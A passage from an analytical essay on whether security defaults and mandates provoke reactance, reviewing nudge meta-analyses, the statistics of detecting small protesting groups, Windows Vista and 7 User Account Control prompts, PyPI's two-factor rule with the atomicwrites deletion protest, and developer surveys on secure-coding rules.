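A more recent analysis combined 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million participants. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on self-regulation, reports an average effect of 0.27, which fell to 0.004 after a correction for the larger effects of small studies. Structure nudges had the largest average effect, 0.40, but their lead over other kinds of nudge was not statistically reliable. Most of the underlying meta-analyses were of low quality, and only three were preregistered, meaning that the researchers had committed to an analysis plan in advance.

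| Analysis | All nudges | Defaults, or the category that includes them |
|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | | 0.68 (defaults) |
| Mertens and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.43 | 0.62 (defaults) |
| Maier and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.12 (structure) |
| Maier and colleagues, most precise results | 0.11 | 0.23 (structure) |
| 14 meta-analyses, in *Emotion Beyond Bias* | 0.27 | 0.40 (structure) |
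| The same, corrected for small studies | 0.004 | |

An average near zero could mean that nudges do nothing, or that about as many backfire as work. Replication Index's blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correction models imply the second. From these models, it estimates the standard deviation of the true effects at 0.3 for Maier and colleagues and 0.5 for a model like one that Szaszi and colleagues used. With an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 45% of nudges would backfire. Yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. Either researchers have run a great many nudges that backfired and published almost none of them, or the true effects don't follow a bell curve. In the second case, there may be many effects close to zero, a few large positive ones and few negative ones. The published data fit both possibilities.

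It seems unlikely that many studies in which defaults backfired have gone unpublished. A test for missing studies suggested that there were eight, all with large positive effects, and adding them raised the average effect to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues, who ran the test, suggest that researchers don't bother to publish another demonstration that defaults work, but warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Large effects on real behaviour, such as those in the German electricity trial, are more reassuring. When an American firm with more than 10,000 employees began enrolling them in its savings plan automatically, participation rose from about 37% to nearly 86%, according to Science News' *Nudging people to make good choices can backfire* (2017). This was a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment, but selective publication is unlikely to explain a rise of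 49 points.

Replication Index also estimated that an exact repeat of a significant positive result would be significant again 72% of the time. This is encouraging about published successes, but it doesn't show how often nudges backfire because the calculation excludes negative results.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) is the best-known evidence that nudges have smaller effects outside academic journals, but its sample excludes changes of default. It compared 126 trials by American government nudge units, covering 23 million people, with trials published in academic journals. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points in the government trials and 8.7 in the journal trials. The paper did not count booking someone a flu-shot appointment as a change of default, because a person who does nothing remains unvaccinated.

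The 8.7 is hard to interpret. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2* that such averages combine results that can't sensibly be compared. Replication Index traced one example in the data that Mertens and colleagues pooled. A cafeteria served larger portions on some days, and customers ate more. Because many of them finished the dish, the amounts eaten varied little, and the effect size came out at 3.08. Measured by calories in the whole meal, it was about 0.8.

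### Anger at messages and doing the opposite

The main pooled evidence on reactance itself is Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies of persuasive messages, with 4,942 participants, which supported Dillard and Shen's view of reactance as a blend of anger and negative thoughts. The best-supported finding in the field is that forceful, controlling language arouses anger and counter-argument, and several research groups have reproduced it. These studies mostly measure feelings, thoughts and attitudes that participants report minutes after reading a message.

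The evidence that people then do the opposite of what a message urges is weaker, partly because many experiments compare a forceful message with a mild one and have no group that reads neither. If people follow the mild message more, the forceful one was less persuasive, but it may still have moved them in the intended direction. This limits Bensley and Wu's anti-drinking experiment as evidence of a boomerang effect.

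Field results can be just as ambiguous. Science News describes a project that sent one of three text messages to 21,442 people in New Orleans who had not seen a doctor for more than two years. Of those who got plain information about a free appointment, 1% signed up, compared with 0.7% of those urged to take care of themselves so that they could take care of the people they loved. If the groups were of equal size, that is a difference of about 20 people, and chance would produce one as large roughly one time in twenty. The economist Mette Trier Damgaard suspects that guilt or shame, not defiance, explains the lower rate.

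A well-known finding that people want what others forbid has failed to replicate. In 1972, Driscoll, Davis and Lipetz reported that couples whose parents interfered more in the relationship over several months grew more in love, which they named the Romeo and Juliet effect. Sinclair, Hood and Wright repeated the study in 2014 for a journal issue devoted to preregistered replications, and found that disapproval from family and friends went with less love and commitment. Neither study could assign parents to interfere, so neither cleanly tests cause. The failed replication removes one of the most quoted examples of defiance outside the laboratory, but it doesn't affect the research on controlling language, which rests on random assignment.

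The closest pooled evidence on reactance to defaults is *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), which combined 117 results from 23 publications that compared disclosed nudges with undisclosed ones. Defaults accounted for 88% of the results. Disclosure slightly strengthened the nudges' effect on behaviour, by 0.12 standard deviations. This gain is doubtful, since it disappeared under two corrections for publication bias and grew under another. It also disappeared when the analysis used only studies that included a group without any nudge.

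Seventeen of the results concerned negative reactions such as feeling one's freedom threatened. Disclosure raised these by 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.10. That is about a tenth of a point on the nine-point threat scale that Michaelsen and his colleagues used. The 17 results come from six publications, including several of the experiments on disclosed defaults already described, so they summarise that evidence rather than add to it. They also compare disclosed nudges with undisclosed ones, so a default that angered people equally in both cases would show no difference. Only two of the 117 results came from field settings.

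### Why a small protesting group is hard to detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study will get a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people choose the protected option at rates of *s*₁ and *s*₂. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the smallest gap that a study can detect with 80% power is about

2.8 × √[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*n*₁ + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)/*n*₂]

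The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which the significance threshold requires, and 0.84, which the 80% requires.

With 110 people in each group and rates near one half, the smallest gap that can be reliably detected is about 19 percentage points. Arad and Rubinstein's groups within each country were roughly this size. The difference in acceptance between students who had no government order and those who gave their opinion after choosing was 19 points in Germany, 13 in the United States and 11 in Israel, so only the German gap was large enough to detect reliably. Pooling the three countries gives groups of 366 and 382 students and lowers the detectable gap to about 10 points, which is smaller than the pooled difference of about 15 points (77% against 63%). The drop in hypothetical acceptance is therefore well supported, but the differences between countries are much less certain.

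Few safeguards are likely to lower protection by 15 points. If a default lowers it from 80% to 74%, a study needs about 770 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Detecting a drop from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 per group, because halving the drop roughly quadruples the required sample.

These calculations assume that nobody joins because of the default. In practice some people do, and they offset the protesters in the total. An experiment measures the protected share with the default (*t*) and without it (*p*, as before), but not what each person would have done in the other group. The share of people who would protect themselves without the default but not with it could be anything from *p* − *t* (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *t*. If a default raises protection from 40% to 77%, anywhere from none to 23 of every 100 people could have left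 in protest. In the hurricane-relief experiment, the totals alone allow the possibility, though it is hardly believable, that everyone who would have donated under active choice refused the donation default and other people took their place.

Average ratings similarly hide small groups of people who react strongly. Suppose a default infuriates one person in twenty, who rates the threat to freedom three points higher on a nine-point scale, and does not affect anyone else. The average rises by 0.15 points. With a standard deviation of about two points, as in the Swedish team's data, detecting that rise would take some 2,800 people in each group. Looking at the distribution of the ratings, as that team did, is a better way to find such people.

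Dividing participants by trait reactance might also reveal the group, but comparing subgroups requires even more people. Testing whether an effect is six points larger in one half of the sample than in the other takes about four times as many people as testing for a six-point effect overall.

Measuring only the main outcome can miss resistance. Science News reports an experiment by Damgaard and Christina Gravert in which a Danish charity e-mailed more than 17,000 past donors and sent about half of them a reminder a week later. The reminded group made 46 donations, against 30 in the other group. But over the next month, 318 of the people reminded unsubscribed from the list, against 186 of the others. That gap is only about one and a half percentage points, but the groups were large enough for the experiment to detect it. The 16 extra donations could more easily be due to chance than the 132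 extra unsubscriptions. Damgaard and Gravert concluded that the lost subscribers cost the charity more than the donations brought in. People may have unsubscribed because repeated e-mails annoyed them, not because they felt their freedom was threatened.

People who stay with a default can also be unhappy with it. In a survey of more than 6,000 employees in an Illinois state retirement system, also described by Science News, 17% of those who ended up in the plan by default strongly wished they could change, compared with 8% of those who deliberately chose it. Initial choices were permanent, so opt-out rates could not reflect this regret.

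### How selective publication could favour backfires

Mertens and her critics worried that journals prefer nudges that work, which would hide backfires. A preference for surprising results would instead make backfires look more common than they are. A well-meant safeguard that made things worse is more newsworthy than another default that raised participation, and Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect that researchers leave unsurprising successes unpublished.

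Small studies make the distortion worse. Suppose a default lowers protection from 80% to 74%, and many teams each test it with 110 people per group. Fewer than one team in five will get a significant result, because the observed gap must be at least 11 points to be significant. The teams that do will report an average drop of about 14 points, more than twice the true one. If only those teams publish, a reader will find several studies that all report a large backfire. If the default has no effect at all, about one team in forty will still find a significant drop by chance.

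This mechanism can't have produced Arad and Rubinstein's main result on its own, since a 15-point gap between groups of more than 360 is far larger than chance would produce. It is a greater risk for findings that researchers notice only after splitting a sample by personality, country or decision speed, because each split is another chance for a surprising result. Preregistration limits this risk by fixing the comparisons in advance. Researchers had preregistered 20 of the 117 results that Bruns, Fillon and colleagues pooled, and none of the 17 on negative reactions.

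## Windows Vista's administrator prompts

Windows Vista, which Microsoft released to consumers in 2007, asked for permission before any action that affected the whole computer. This feature, User Account Control (UAC), was on by default, and people soon complained about its prompts. Microsoft had click data from millions of computer sessions, so small samples are less of a problem here than in most experiments on defaults, but the data don't show how people felt.

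### What Microsoft wanted from the prompts

Earlier versions of Windows steered people towards an administrator account, which can change any part of the system, so software makers wrote programs that assumed administrator rights, often without needing them. Malicious software that got into such an account also had full control. Limited accounts were safer but impractical. In *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*, the Microsoft engineer Russinovich describes companies that had moved their staff to limited accounts but left travelling employees as administrators, because only administrators could change the time zone in Windows XP.

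Vista ran most programs with limited rights, even for administrators. When an administrator logged on, Windows created two tokens (records of what the user's programs may do), one limited and one with full rights, and gave programs the limited one by default. If an old program tried to save its settings in a protected folder, Windows silently redirected them to a private folder. If a program still needed full rights, usually to install something or change a system setting, Windows asked the user for approval first.

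The screen faded and a box appeared that the user had to answer before doing anything else. A stripe across the box was blue for parts of Windows, grey for software with another company's digital signature and orange for unsigned software. Administrators clicked Continue or Cancel, and people with limited accounts needed an administrator's password. The box identified the program but did not explain what the program would do with administrator rights.

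Microsoft also meant the prompts to pressure software makers. If a program required administrator rights every time it started, its users would see a prompt each time, and their complaints would give its maker a reason to change it. According to CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008), David Cross, a manager on the team that developed UAC, told a security conference, "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users."

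For the same reason, Microsoft did not let people exempt programs they trusted, although users had been asking for this since the Vista beta. Russinovich explains in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that software makers might have had their installers add their programs to a list of exemptions. Someone who used such a program daily therefore had to keep approving it, partly to put pressure on its maker.

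### How often people saw prompts and how they answered

Fathi's *User Account Control*, an October 2008 post on Microsoft's engineering blog, gives the company's most detailed figures. A session lasts from logging on to logging off, up to 24 hours. Service Pack 1 was an update to Vista.

| | Original Vista | Vista with Service Pack 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
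| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent sources of prompts | 17 | 29 |

The number of different programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 in Vista's first months to 168,149 in August 2008. The pressure on software makers seems to have worked, but prompts would have become rarer anyway as machines aged, because people install software and change settings mostly when a computer is new. Microsoft was slower to fix its own software, and Windows still produced about 40% of all prompts.

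Users gained from the better software even if they approved every prompt without reading it, because a program with limited rights can do less damage if malicious software takes it over.

Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit. The approval rate doesn't show whether he was right, because most prompts presumably came from legitimate software that the user had just started, and a careful reader would also have approved nearly all of them. The refusal rate of about one in ten is perhaps more surprising.

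A laboratory study by Microsoft is better evidence. Only 13% of the participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a Vista prompt, and some did not remember seeing one at all. They may have become habituated to the prompts, or they may have read them without understanding them. When Microsoft tested new designs, which showed where a file came from and asked a clearer question, 83% could explain the prompt. Much of the problem was therefore probably the design, although some of the improvement may have come from people paying more attention to a prompt they had never seen before. Fathi does not say how many people took part in either test.

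### Complaints and measured switching off

In the March 2008 issue of *Maximum PC* magazine, the editor in chief claimed that User Account Control (UAC) was so annoying that "most users turn it off after mere moments". Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) responded with data from 9 million sessions between October and December 2007, excluding Microsoft's own computers and pre-release versions. UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%.

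Cross later cited 88% as the share of users with UAC on, but it is a share of sessions, so it gives more weight to people who log on often. Microsoft also had an interest in a high figure. It generally collected such data from people who had agreed to send it, and those annoyed enough to disable UAC may have been less willing to agree. Even if UAC had been off in twice as many sessions as Microsoft reported, it would still have been on in about three-quarters of all sessions.

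Some people who left UAC on probably wanted it off. Fathi calls the setting "admittedly hard to find", so inertia kept UAC on for some users, as it had kept some seat-belt interlocks in place. Users could also get past a prompt in a second by clicking Continue, so they had less reason to disable UAC than drivers had to disable the interlock.

The public complaints suggest much wider resistance. Months before consumers could buy Vista, Minasi (2006), in *Getting to Know User Account Control*, called UAC the Vista feature that "nearly everyone loves to hate". He said it had irritated him too, until he learned how it worked. By 2008 Fathi had alluded to a television commercial about the feature, and The Register (2009) wrote that the internet was full of advice on turning it off, but nobody had counted how many people followed that advice. Reviewers tend to try new systems on freshly installed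 computers, where prompts are most frequent, so their experience was probably worse than that of an ordinary owner a few months later.

Computerwoche's *Users turning off UAC put their PCs at risk says Microsoft* reports that on one day, UAC was disabled on nearly 23% of the computers where Microsoft found certain dangerous infections. This figure does not show how many owners had chosen to disable UAC, because malicious software that gains administrator rights can also disable it.

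### The Windows 7 redesign

Microsoft concluded that the prompts were too frequent, and for Windows 7, in 2009, it tried to show fewer of them and make them clearer. Vista had offered only two positions, on and off. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, a post of January 2009, describes four:

- Windows asks about every system change, as in Vista.
- Windows asks only when a program tries to make a change, not when users change Windows settings themselves. This was the new default.
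- Windows asks in the same cases but does not dim the screen. The dimming marked a separate desktop on which other software could not fake or answer the prompt.
- Windows never asks, and UAC is off.

Under the new default, most Windows components received administrator rights without a prompt if they carried the Windows signature and were in a folder that limited users could not change. Microsoft also merged some consecutive prompts. Its *What's New in User Account Control* lists those for file operations and for running installers from Internet Explorer.

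The intermediate settings helped people who objected only to the prompts. In Vista, turning UAC off to stop the prompts also disabled a protection that limited what an infected Internet Explorer could change. Similarly, drivers who disconnected the interlock usually lost its reminder too.

Microsoft tested the new default on ordinary users of a pre-release version, giving half of them the new default and half Vista's behaviour. DeVaan reported in *Update on UAC*, a February 2009 post, that people found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. Users saw more than two prompts in about 15% of sessions under Vista's behaviour and 4% under the new default. The total number of prompts fell less steeply, by about 29% from Vista to Windows 7, according to a Microsoft figure reported by De Maesschalck (2009) in *Microsoft*.

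DeVaan also found "no meaningful difference" between the groups in how many people had malicious software on their computers. This is weak evidence that the new default was as safe, because he does not give the size of the groups. Infections that Microsoft's scanner catches and removes are probably uncommon, so detecting a difference would take very large groups.

The security drawback first became a public issue during testing, when critics pointed out that a program already running on the computer could turn UAC off without asking the user. DeVaan replied that this was not a vulnerability, since the malicious software would have to get onto the computer first. Readers of his post were unconvinced, and within days Microsoft gave in, announcing in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* that changing the UAC level would require confirmation.

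The exemption for Windows components still had a more general weakness, because software already running with limited rights could exploit it to gain full rights without a prompt. Russinovich acknowledged this in July 2009 but argued that malicious software could also trick people into approving Vista's prompts, so the new default was "no more or less secure". He is probably right about determined attackers, but Vista's prompts at least gave careful users a chance to refuse, which the exemption removed.

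After Windows 7 was released, Wisniewski, of the security firm Sophos, tried ten malware samples on it with the default UAC setting and no antivirus program. eWeek's *Windows 7 UAC Is Ineffective Security Solution for Malware, Sophos Says* reports that two did not work, seven ran without a prompt and one triggered a prompt. This shows that UAC is a poor substitute for antivirus software, but it doesn't show whether the redesign weakened protection, because the reported test had no comparison with Vista. The seven samples may not have needed administrator rights, in which case they would have run without a prompt on Vista too.

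Windows 11 still has UAC in the milder form that Windows 7 introduced. In 2025 Microsoft was testing a stricter option, administrator protection, which requires a PIN, fingerprint or face scan for administrator actions and no longer exempts Windows components.

### Reactance, habituation or effort

Microsoft did not publish any measure of whether people felt that UAC threatened their freedom, so the case for reactance rests on complaints. Some of these sound like reactance. One user whom Fathi quotes disliked being "continuously asked" about things they had just told the computer to do, and another found it "very aggravating" to have to approve every little thing. People who own a computer and hold its administrator account may well resent having to confirm their own commands. But both users were also complaining about repetition, which is annoying even to someone who doesn't feel controlled.

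The number of prompts seems to have mattered more than the loss of rights. Windows 7 still ran an administrator's programs with limited rights but asked about fewer things. If people had mainly resented the limits, fewer prompts should not have satisfied them. Microsoft reported positive feedback, and most of the testers who commented on its January 2009 post preferred the new version to Vista's. But Microsoft was judging its own product, and volunteer testers are not typical users. Reactance could build up over repeated prompts, so the threshold of two prompts a session doesn't rule it out.

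The critics' behaviour is harder to reconcile with reactance. In February 2009, they were asking Microsoft for an additional prompt to tell them if a program tried to change the UAC level. In January, one commenter had demanded that Windows give people control of their own computers, by which they meant a way to run a program without the administrator rights it requested. These people cared about their freedom to decide, but they thought software makers threatened it at least as much as Microsoft did.

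Effort best explains why people disabled UAC. Fathi says that some of those who did were "power users", who presumably install software and change settings more than others and so saw more prompts. They were also more likely to find the setting that turned it off, so it is hard to tell whether they were more annoyed or just more able to act on their annoyance. Habituation and confusing prompts better explain why so few people could say what a prompt was about. DeVaan described a reflex to "answer yes", a problem that makers of AI coding agents later faced too.

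Overall, the default did not backfire. Few home users had run Windows XP with limited rights, so *p* in the earlier formula, the share who would have protected themselves without the default, was close to zero and could hardly fall. With UAC on in 88% of sessions, far more people ran their programs with limited rights than before. Many of them probably learned to click Continue without reading, but on Windows XP an administrator's programs had full rights from the start, without any such prompt.

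## Python's two-factor rule and the claim that programmers resist protection

Some of the people who turned off Vista's prompts were power users who knew where to find the setting. Programmers are better than almost anyone at finding such settings, and an incident in July 2022 suggests that they may also have less patience with being protected. The Python Package Index (PyPI) announced that the maintainers of its most downloaded packages would have to use two-factor authentication (2FA), and one of them deleted his package in protest.

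PyPI is the public site where Python programmers publish packages of code for others to reuse. The people who maintain these packages are often unpaid. Anyone who steals a maintainer's password can release a malicious version of the package, which then runs on the computers of people who install it. With two-factor authentication (2FA), a stolen password is not enough, because logging in also requires a code from an app or a hardware key.

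Like the seat-belt interlock, the rule was a requirement rather than a default, since maintainers could not decline it and keep full control of their packages. It was only loosely paternalistic, because it mainly protects the people who download packages, much as the Dutch donor law protects patients.

### The atomicwrites protest

The rule covered the top 1% of projects by downloads, which PyPI called "critical". Vumetric's *PyPI mandates 2FA for critical projects, developer pushes back* (2022), a summary of a news report, gave the totals as 3,818 projects and 8,218 accounts. A PyPI package called ctx had recently been hijacked in what turned out to be an "ethical" hacking experiment gone wrong. PyPI offered maintainers 4,000 free hardware keys, sponsored by Google, to ease the burden of the rule.

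Markus Unterwaditzer maintained atomicwrites, a package that helps programs save files without leaving them half-written. After he received an e-mail congratulating him on the project's critical status, he deleted the package and uploaded a new version. TechTarget's *PyPI phishing renews call for mandatory 2FA, package signing* quotes a post announcing that "now it's no longer a critical project".

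In *Stop Allowing deleting things from PyPI?* (2022), Donald Stufft, a PyPI administrator, wrote that "a handful of people" had taken offence at the two-factor rule and that one had deleted his project. The deletion broke the software of people who relied on older versions, according to a summary by the podcast Talk Python. Stufft spent about an hour restoring 35 files by hand to bring those versions back.

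*better? wording*, a revision of python-atomicwrites' project description, shows how Unterwaditzer changed his explanation. He first wrote that PyPI wanted him to enable 2FA "just because I maintain this package, which I don't care for", and that the package was now unmaintained. It is unclear whether "which" refers to the package or the demand. In the revised version, he blamed the demand and "the mess resulting from a stunt of mine", and added that Python's built-in functions were probably good enough for most purposes.

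Parts of this look like reactance. The words "just because" suggest that he thought the demand unjustified, and deleting the package was a direct attempt to escape it. The effort of enabling 2FA is a weaker explanation than it first seems. Maintainers who did not enable it stood to lose the ability to publish new versions, as the blog post *Yes, I have opinions on your open source contributions* explains in defence of the rule. A man who had lost interest in his package could have ignored the e-mail without any harm to himself. He instead went out of his way to remove the label, and called it a stunt.

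But Unterwaditzer also had a practical complaint, that PyPI was asking him to do unpaid work on a package he thought most people no longer needed. Another maintainer, who replied to Stufft, had two critical packages that had been obsolete for years. He sympathised with Unterwaditzer's annoyance at being forced, but thought everyone should use 2FA. Nobody asked either man to rate his anger or how far he felt PyPI was deciding for him, so calling the protest reactance is an inference from a few sentences and one act.

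PyPI's wording may have made the demand seem bigger than it was. In *A defunct project of mine has been categorized as "critical"*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, one participant explained that maintainers could upload without a second factor by using an API token, a long code that replaces a password. Another replied that the notice implied otherwise, because it said maintainers "will be required" to enable 2FA to add new releases. Forceful language like this makes people angry in experiments on persuasive messages, and here it also seems to have misled people about what they were losing.

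### What followed when the rule reached everyone

When PyPI announced its two-factor rule, users had already chosen to turn on 2FA for more than 28,000 accounts, over three times as many as the rule would cover.

PyPI (2023) describes the response to the 2022 announcement as mixed, ranging from applause to people deciding to distribute their code elsewhere, but does not say how many left. In May 2023 it still extended the requirement to everyone who maintains a package, effective by the end of the year. It had started with the top 1% partly because it feared burdening maintainers and its own support team. By 2023 it was more confident in its system, and GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, was planning the same requirement for its contributors. PyPI had also introduced trusted publishing, which lets a maintainer's automated tools upload new versions without a long-lived password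 or token.

In the announcement, PyPI also responded to the objection that only companies benefit from such security and that unpaid developers should not have to provide it. PyPI said individuals are more exposed than companies, which can hire staff to check the code they use and often have insurance. The objection is about fairness, so a maintainer could hold it without feeling that their freedom was threatened, and might drop it if a company paid for their time.

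The rule took effect for every user on 1 January 2024. People without 2FA could still log in, browse and download, but they could not upload files or manage a project, as PyPI (2023) had explained in a notice the month before. Fiedler (2024), in *2FA Required for PyPI*, lists the blog posts, podcast interviews and e-mails that PyPI had used to prepare its users.

By August 2024, more than 140,000 accounts had 2FA, five times as many as in July 2022. PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024), a review of the year by the engineer in charge, puts the total number of accounts at about 850,000. Most of the accounts without 2FA were presumably dormant, since about 80% of the people who had logged in since January had it. The other 20% couldn't do anything on the site that required 2FA. Some may have been refusing to enable it and others may have had nothing to publish, but PyPI's figures don't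 distinguish between them.

GitHub's rule produced a similar result. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the code contributors who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled. GitHub calls this an "opt-in rate", although enrollment was mandatory. Support requests about 2FA fell even though many people had just begun using it, which GitHub attributes to user research before the launch and better support procedures.

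According to PyPI (2025), more than 52% of active users had a form of 2FA that a fake login page cannot capture, such as a hardware key, even though the rule also accepted codes from an app. Convenience may partly explain this, because PyPI had recently begun asking people who used app codes to confirm logins by e-mail as well, which made the safer method easier to use.

PyPI gained more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, so the rule did not drive away enough programmers to stop the index from growing, though some may have left. The support team also resolved 2,221 account recovery requests that year. PyPI does not say how many came from people who had lost their second factor, but in 2023 it had listed lockouts among the rule's drawbacks.

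### One protest among thousands of accounts

The first rule covered about 8,200 account holders, including Unterwaditzer. If Stufft's "handful" meant ten people, about one in eight hundred objected openly. These were early reactions, since the rule would not take effect for months, and the count would not include quieter resistance, such as a maintainer letting a package lapse, handing it to somebody else or publishing elsewhere without saying why.

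The protest became known because it broke other people's software. An equally angry maintainer could have deleted a package that nobody used without anyone noticing, and reporters had no reason to write about a maintainer who spent five minutes setting up 2FA. The episode therefore shows how one person reacted but gives almost no information about how common that reaction was.

The high compliance rates also have a weakness as evidence, because they show that the rule worked but not how people felt about it. Drivers in 1974 could unplug the interlock and keep driving, so researchers could count those who minded enough to do so. PyPI maintainers had no such option, and many who enrolled may have been as annoyed as Unterwaditzer but unwilling to give up their packages.

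The rule is unlikely to have caused a net backfire in the number of protected accounts. In the formula used earlier, backfire requires people who would have protected themselves to stop doing so in protest. The 28,000 voluntary users already met the requirement, so they would have had to turn off a protection they had chosen and lose access to their projects. Unterwaditzer was apparently not one of them, since he complained that PyPI wanted him to enable 2FA. His refusal left the number of protected accounts no lower than it would have been without the rule.

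His protest harmed the users of his package, whom the rule was supposed to protect. They temporarily lost access to the old versions and permanently lost a maintained package. Deleting a project also frees its name, and Stufft pointed out that a stranger could then register it and publish malicious code to people who still trusted it. Unterwaditzer prevented this by re-registering the name immediately. Counting protected accounts would not have revealed the danger, because a few protesters can matter a great deal when thousands of other people depend on each of them.

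Stufft responded by proposing that PyPI stop letting authors delete most projects. He argued that the index had often benefited everyone by taking powers away from maintainers, such as the ability to replace an uploaded file. Some maintainers supported him, but the one with the two obsolete packages warned that removing more power would annoy more people, who would find ways to sabotage their own packages. That maintainer suggested letting authors mark a package as deprecated and then withdraw it in stages. PyPI has since added a way to archive a project, which tells users that nobody is maintaining it. If this had existed in 2022, a maintainer in Unterwaditzer's position could have used it to stop maintaining a project without breaking anything.

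### Why programmers might be more prone to reactance

Brehm's theory ties reactance to freedoms that people value and feel able to use, which gives some reason to expect programmers to react more strongly than other people. Programmers choose and adapt their own tools, and many see control over them as part of doing the job well. Stufft wrote that package authors generally want "the power to do anything they want at all with their projects". *The Social Psychology of Software Security (Psycurity)* (Gren and Feldt, 2024) describes a related conflict within companies. Proposed solutions to security problems often involve stricter controls and processes, while software teams have moved towards "agile" methods, which put flexibility ahead of process.

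Programmers may also trust their own judgment of technical risks, so a safeguard designed for everybody can seem to them like one designed for people who know less. They can act on their annoyance because they know how to change settings and look for gaps in a rule. Unterwaditzer, for example, saw that a fresh upload would lose the label that triggered the requirement.

This argument is plausible, but skill is a poor reason to expect more reactance. Programmers, like Vista's power users, could override safeguards more often than other people without resenting them more. Expertise could also reduce reactance, since people who understand how attackers use stolen passwords have more reason to want a second factor. The people who adopted 2FA voluntarily show that technical confidence often goes with caution.

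A culture that prizes control does not necessarily oppose security, either. Gren and Feldt cite a 2019 meta-analysis which found that people's compliance with information-security policies depends much more on their attitudes, personal ethics and sense of what others expect than on the effort of complying or the severity of the threat. If that holds for programmers, how readily a team complies should depend on whether its members take security seriously, whatever their individual temperaments.

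### What developers say about security rules

In *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?*, Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues (2021) surveyed 194 industry software developers between March and September 2020 about secure-coding guidelines, which are rules for avoiding known kinds of weakness in programs. Developers rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages below are grouped by work experience.

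| Statement | Under 3 years | 3–5 years | 6–10 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have the skills to write secure code | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| You have the freedom you need to write secure code | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Ignoring guidelines is OK if you deliver faster | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Ignoring unreasonable guidelines is not as wrong | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| The guidelines force you to change your work habits | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

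Of all the excuses in the survey, developers on average most firmly rejected ignoring the guidelines to deliver work faster. They were more tolerant of ignoring unreasonable guidelines. Gasiba and colleagues call this general agreement, but that overstates it. The averages are close to the neutral 3, and developers were asked only whether such a breach is "not as wrong". Still, developers seem to reserve some right to judge whether a rule makes sense. This surprised Gasiba, since in his experience a developer's job is to comply with the guidelines, not to question them.

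The most experienced programmers in the survey rated their own skills highest, yet they were the least willing to ignore guidelines for speed and the least likely to feel that the guidelines forced them to change their habits. This suggests that confidence and skill don't make programmers resist protection, but the survey is a limited test of that. Senior developers may have written some of the guidelines or be used to them, and people who hated working under such rules may have left the industry. The differences are also modest, about half a point on a scale where answers typically varied by about a point.

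Python developers were somewhat more willing than others to ignore guidelines for the sake of speed, averaging 2.7 compared with 2.2 or 2.3 for the other languages. Gasiba and colleagues suggest that people often use Python for prototypes and get used to writing "quick and dirty" code. That explanation concerns working habits rather than resentment of authority.

The survey also asked developers who did not use the guidelines why not. The most common answers were that security was not a requirement (12 people) and that the company focused on products instead (9). Other reasons included limited knowledge, lack of time and reliance on automated checking tools. None was that the guidelines took away the developer's freedom. Respondents who disliked being told what to do may have given a more respectable reason, as some drivers may have done when they blamed the shoulder harness. But in many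 of their companies nobody checked whether developers followed the guidelines, so developers were often under little pressure that they could resent.

All the respondents were volunteers whom the researchers recruited through professional contacts, social media and universities. People who answer a survey about secure coding probably care about it more than most, and few will readily admit to cutting corners. The survey is therefore a better guide to what developers consider acceptable than to what they do under deadline pressure.

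Interviews point in a similar direction. Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022), in *DASP*, interviewed 28 practitioners (19 engineers and 9 security specialists) about why developers do or do not adopt security practices. They sorted the answers by capability, opportunity and motivation. Their example of an emotional obstacle is developers' frustration when managers do not support them in putting security first, which is nearly the opposite of anger at being made to do so. In another example, a developer intends to follow a guideline after learning the reason for it. This fits the survey, in which developers were least comfortable with rules that seemed unreasonable.

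### Wanting autonomy and reacting against protection

To test the claim that programmers are unusually prone to reactance, researchers would have to give a trait-reactance questionnaire to programmers and to people of similar age and education in other jobs. The survey and the interviews covered only people who work in software, and neither measured trait reactance. Gren and Feldt found only one study of individual psychology in secure software development, by Larios-Vargas and colleagues. With so little research, the claim is untested and may still be true. Even a clear difference in scores would be modest evidence, because the trait scales predict behaviour poorly.

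People who want autonomy and people who feel reactance can look alike when they refuse a rule. Those who want autonomy would be satisfied by getting to decide, and may then choose the protection. Developers in the survey mostly agreed that they had the freedom they needed to write secure code, and nothing in their answers suggests that they saw freedom and security as opposed. Someone experiencing reactance objects to the pressure itself, and may reject a protection they would otherwise have chosen, as Arad and Rubinstein's students appeared to do with the savings plan.

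Several complaints about PyPI's rule concerned who decides. One participant in the deletion debate had deep reservations about the "critical" label because authors had no control over it. He imagined somebody using automated downloads to push a package into the top 1% and lock its author out. He wanted any ban on deletion to apply to all projects or none, and he was not asking for weaker security. A uniform ban would remove more freedom in total than a ban for the top 1%, so his demand would be odd if he mainly resented restriction. It makes more sense as an objection to being singled out by a criterion he could not influence.

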